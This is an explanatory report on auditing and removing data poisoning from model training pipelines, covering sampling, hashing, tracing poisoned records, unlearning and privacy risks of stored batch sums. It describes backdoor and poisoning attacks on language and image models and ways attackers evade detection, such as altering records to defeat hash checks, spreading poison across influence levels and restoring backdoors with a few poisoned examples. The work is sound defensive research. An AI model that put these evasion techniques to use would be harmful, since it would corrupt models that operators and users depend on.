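The chance that a saved sample includes a poisoned record depends on the share of records kept. If 250 poisoned records were hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one only 2.5% of the time. Even so few poisoned records may be enough for an attack, because experiments on language models suggest that the number needed stays roughly the same as the amount of clean data grows.

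The sample may contain a poisoned record that the operator doesn't recognise. One or two examples can confirm that a trigger was in the data once the operator knows what to search for, but they are too few to set off a rule that flags unfamiliar phrases after ten appearances. Reading the sample won't reveal poison that consists of ordinary-looking lists of numbers.

The program can keep a fair sample of an endless stream by reservoir sampling. To keep 10,000 records, it stores the first 10,000, then keeps each later record k with probability 10,000/k, replacing a stored record chosen at random. The choices must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew which records the program would keep could leave those clean. Sampling each batch separately would also help to determine when the poisoned data arrived.

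A saved sample of the raw data lets the operator estimate any new statistic, including counts of feature combinations that nobody had considered. But it can't support exact removal of the poison, because it would contain only about 1% of the poisoned records. The sample's clean records could also serve as a reference for tests that need raw data.

### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. With the common SHA-256 method, each code is 32 bytes long.

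The operator calculates a hash of each batch before deleting it. If the supplier later sends the batch again, a matching hash proves that the records are the ones used in training. The operator can then search them for the new trigger, rerun the batch test and, in linear regression, subtract their contribution to the model exactly. Without the hash, a supplier who had poisoned the original batch could send a clean version and the operator couldn't tell. The audit still depends on the supplier resending the data, and a supplier who poisoned the batch may claim to have lost it.

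A hash of a large batch reveals nothing useful about its content, but a hash of one short record may reveal the record, because someone could hash every plausible record and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long secret value to each record before hashing it.

If the operator keeps a hash of each record and another organisation later publishes the exact records used in an attack, the operator can check whether any of them ever entered the pipeline. Hashes for a million records take up 32 megabytes. The check finds only exact copies, so an attacker could evade it by changing a comma in each record.

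The operator must hash the data exactly as the training program read it. If the program cleaned or reformatted the supplier's file first, the operator should hash both versions. The log of hashes also needs protection, because someone who gained access to it could replace the hashes.

### Tracing bad behaviour to training records

With the full training data, an operator can work backwards from a harmful output. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this for code-completion models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. Their program, CodeTracer, starts from a user's report of a malicious completion. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search program finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model then judges each file.

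In the main tests, most attacks planted 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files on average, and removing the files it found reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or lower. It doesn't need stored gradients or checkpoints, but it does need the whole training set. If the operator had kept only a random 1% of the files, the chance that the sample included at least one of the 20 poisoned files would have been 18%.

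Even with a low false-positive rate, most flagged files can be clean, which matters when assigning blame. In one test, the program wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.00. Only about 20 files were actually poisoned, so about two out of three flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 extra files does no harm, but the operator should check the flagged files before cutting off a supplier.

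CodeTracer also relies on the poisoned files resembling the harmful output. It still worked when attackers padded the malicious code or added misleading comments. It would probably fail on the number lists that teach a model to answer in German, because German sentences don't resemble lists of integers. An attacker could also invent a malicious completion and report it to incriminate honest data, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports.

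Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, trace poison in models that summarise documents. They estimate how strongly each training record influences the model's performance on 1,000 clean documents, then check the most influential fifth for toxic content, factual errors and other signs of tampering. The method requires both the model and its fine-tuning data. When an attacker spread the poison evenly across high-, medium- and low-influence records, the share of poison detected fell from 90% to 74%.

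Thota and Nilizadeh also propose a test for operators who have only the model. It makes small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as swapping letters or replacing words with synonyms, and measures how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out. Poisoned models were much more sensitive to the changes, and the test detected all of them with no false alarms. It doesn't reveal which records were responsible. An operator with archived checkpoints could run the test on each one to find when the sensitivity began, although Thota and Nilizadeh didn't try this.

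### Removing poison from a neural network

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods a complete and correct list of the poisoned records. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training. No method removed the poison in every test, which covered an image classifier and the language model GPT-2.

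In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images reduced a classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. An operator who had deleted the poisoned records could still use this method, because it needs only clean data. But it usually failed against attacks that targeted particular images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary records, and it moves them in directions that clean data hardly affect. Training on clean data therefore does little to move the parameters back, and an unlearning method would need gradients from the poisoned records. If this is right, deleting a poisoned batch after training also deletes the information needed to undo its effects. The evidence for both explanations comes from linear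 and logistic regressions, so they may not fully explain what happens in large networks.

*Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, argues that poisoning is a particularly good test of unlearning, because a model can stop repeating a text but keep the behavior it learned from it. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type of attack, even though the tests assumed that the operator had identified the poisoned data.

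Thota and Nilizadeh report better results with gradient ascent, which adjusts the model so that it fits the detected records worse. On average it removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour, while retraining removed all of it, and it hardly affected summary quality. Gradient ascent didn't clearly save time on the smaller models, where finding the influential records and unlearning them took 14 minutes each and one retraining run took about 18. For the larger models, finding the records took about three hours and each round of unlearning about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining run.

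Retraining removes only the poison that the operator has found. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the new model learns the same trigger from any poison left in the data. They modify an existing method, which weakens the parameters most closely connected with the known poison, so that it can work when only some of the poison has been found.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared retraining with model editing on a backdoored classifier when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. Retraining without those images left the attack's success rate at 76% to 100%. Editing one layer to remove the directions in which the known poisoned images differed from clean data reduced the rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%.

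However, the earlier layers still responded to the trigger. In one test, a single training step on 120 clean images and eight poisoned ones restored the backdoor, while the same step had almost no effect on a model that had never been backdoored. If a model keeps learning from a stream, an attacker who is still contributing could therefore restore the backdoor almost immediately. An operator with a 1% sample would also know far less than 10% of the poison.

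Tests of the model's outputs can't prove that the poison is gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that for any model, another can have identical outputs and still hold the forgotten information in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. They recommend comparing each layer with the same layer in models retrained without the forgotten data, but an operator who has deleted the raw data can't retrain those models. The method used to remove the data gives stronger assurance, as when a linear regression subtracts known sums.

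### What the stored numbers reveal about people

Separate sums for each batch help the operator to find poison, but they also help an intruder to find people. From successive running averages of equal batches, anyone can calculate the average of batch t:

$$\bar x_t=t\,\hat\mu_t-(t-1)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}$$

Michel and colleagues study an attacker who already knows a person's record and wants to know whether it was in a particular batch. In a clinical dataset, the answer could reveal that the person was treated for addiction. The attacker's chance of success depends on the batch's size and how unusual the record is. That chance doesn't fall as the stream grows, as it would if the attacker saw only the final total.

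Suppose each person has 100 independent measurements and each batch holds 100 people. A typical person's presence shifts the batch's averages enough to produce a signal of about one standard error. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect that person's presence about 26% of the time. In the combined averages of 10,000 people, the signal is a tenth as large, and the test would detect it 6% of the time. More measurements per person or smaller batches make the attack stronger.

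Regression sums can reveal much more than membership. If only one driver in a batch of any size had been drinking, the drinking row of X'X contains that driver's age group, seat belt use and every other covariate, and the matching entry of X'y gives the injury outcome. For a batch of one or two people, the sums determine every value in the records.

Neighbouring checkpoints carry a similar risk. Michel and colleagues trained a simple image classifier with noise added to protect privacy. An attack that compared the parameters before and after the relevant update gave stronger evidence that a record was in the training data than an attack that used only the final model.

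Removing data can also expose people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared models from before and after an exact deletion of 250 records. The comparison distinguished the deleted records with an AUROC of 0.953 (0.5 is chance), and for a single deleted record the AUROC was 0.9998. Their small models overfitted the data, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for a well-fitted regression. Someone who saw only the model after deletion could do no better than chance.

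An operator can reduce these risks by setting a minimum batch size, combining rare categories and restricting access to the sums. Adding random noise to the sums gives further protection but weakens the audit. Adding noise as large as the standard error to a laboratory batch average, for example, would reduce a test's chance of detecting a true average of 53 from 85% to 56%. Subtracting the noisy sums would also no longer remove the batch exactly.

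The operator could also keep separate batch sums for a limited time and then merge them into monthly totals. Merging doesn't affect the model and limits what an intruder can learn, but afterwards the operator can test or remove only whole months.

### Guidance on provenance and retention

Sums over a large and varied batch will often fall outside the General Data Protection Regulation's storage limit, but a row that covers one person, such as the only drunk driver in the batch, may fall within it. The limit clearly applies to a random sample of raw records if the records are personal. The Irish Data Protection Commission advises that organisations must tie storage to a purpose, which suggests that an operator should decide in advance how long it will need the sample for an audit and delete it on schedule.

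Provenance records, which document the data's origin and handling, usually contain much less personal information than the raw data. For each batch, a useful log would include the source, arrival time, number of records, hash, test result and the model version trained on it. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues recommends hashes for datasets collected from the web. The provider publishes the hashes, and anyone who downloads the data uses them to check that nobody has replaced the content since. This protects against tampering after publication, but a dataset that was poisoned from the start would pass the check.

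Early deletion can also make a later erasure request harder to honour. The regulation lets people in some circumstances ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Tavory and colleagues interpret privacy law as also requiring operators to be able to remove a record's effect on a model. But the operator needs a person's record to subtract its contribution from X'X. If the pipeline has already deleted the record, the person would have to supply the same data again, and the operator could confirm the match only if it had kept a hash of that individual record.
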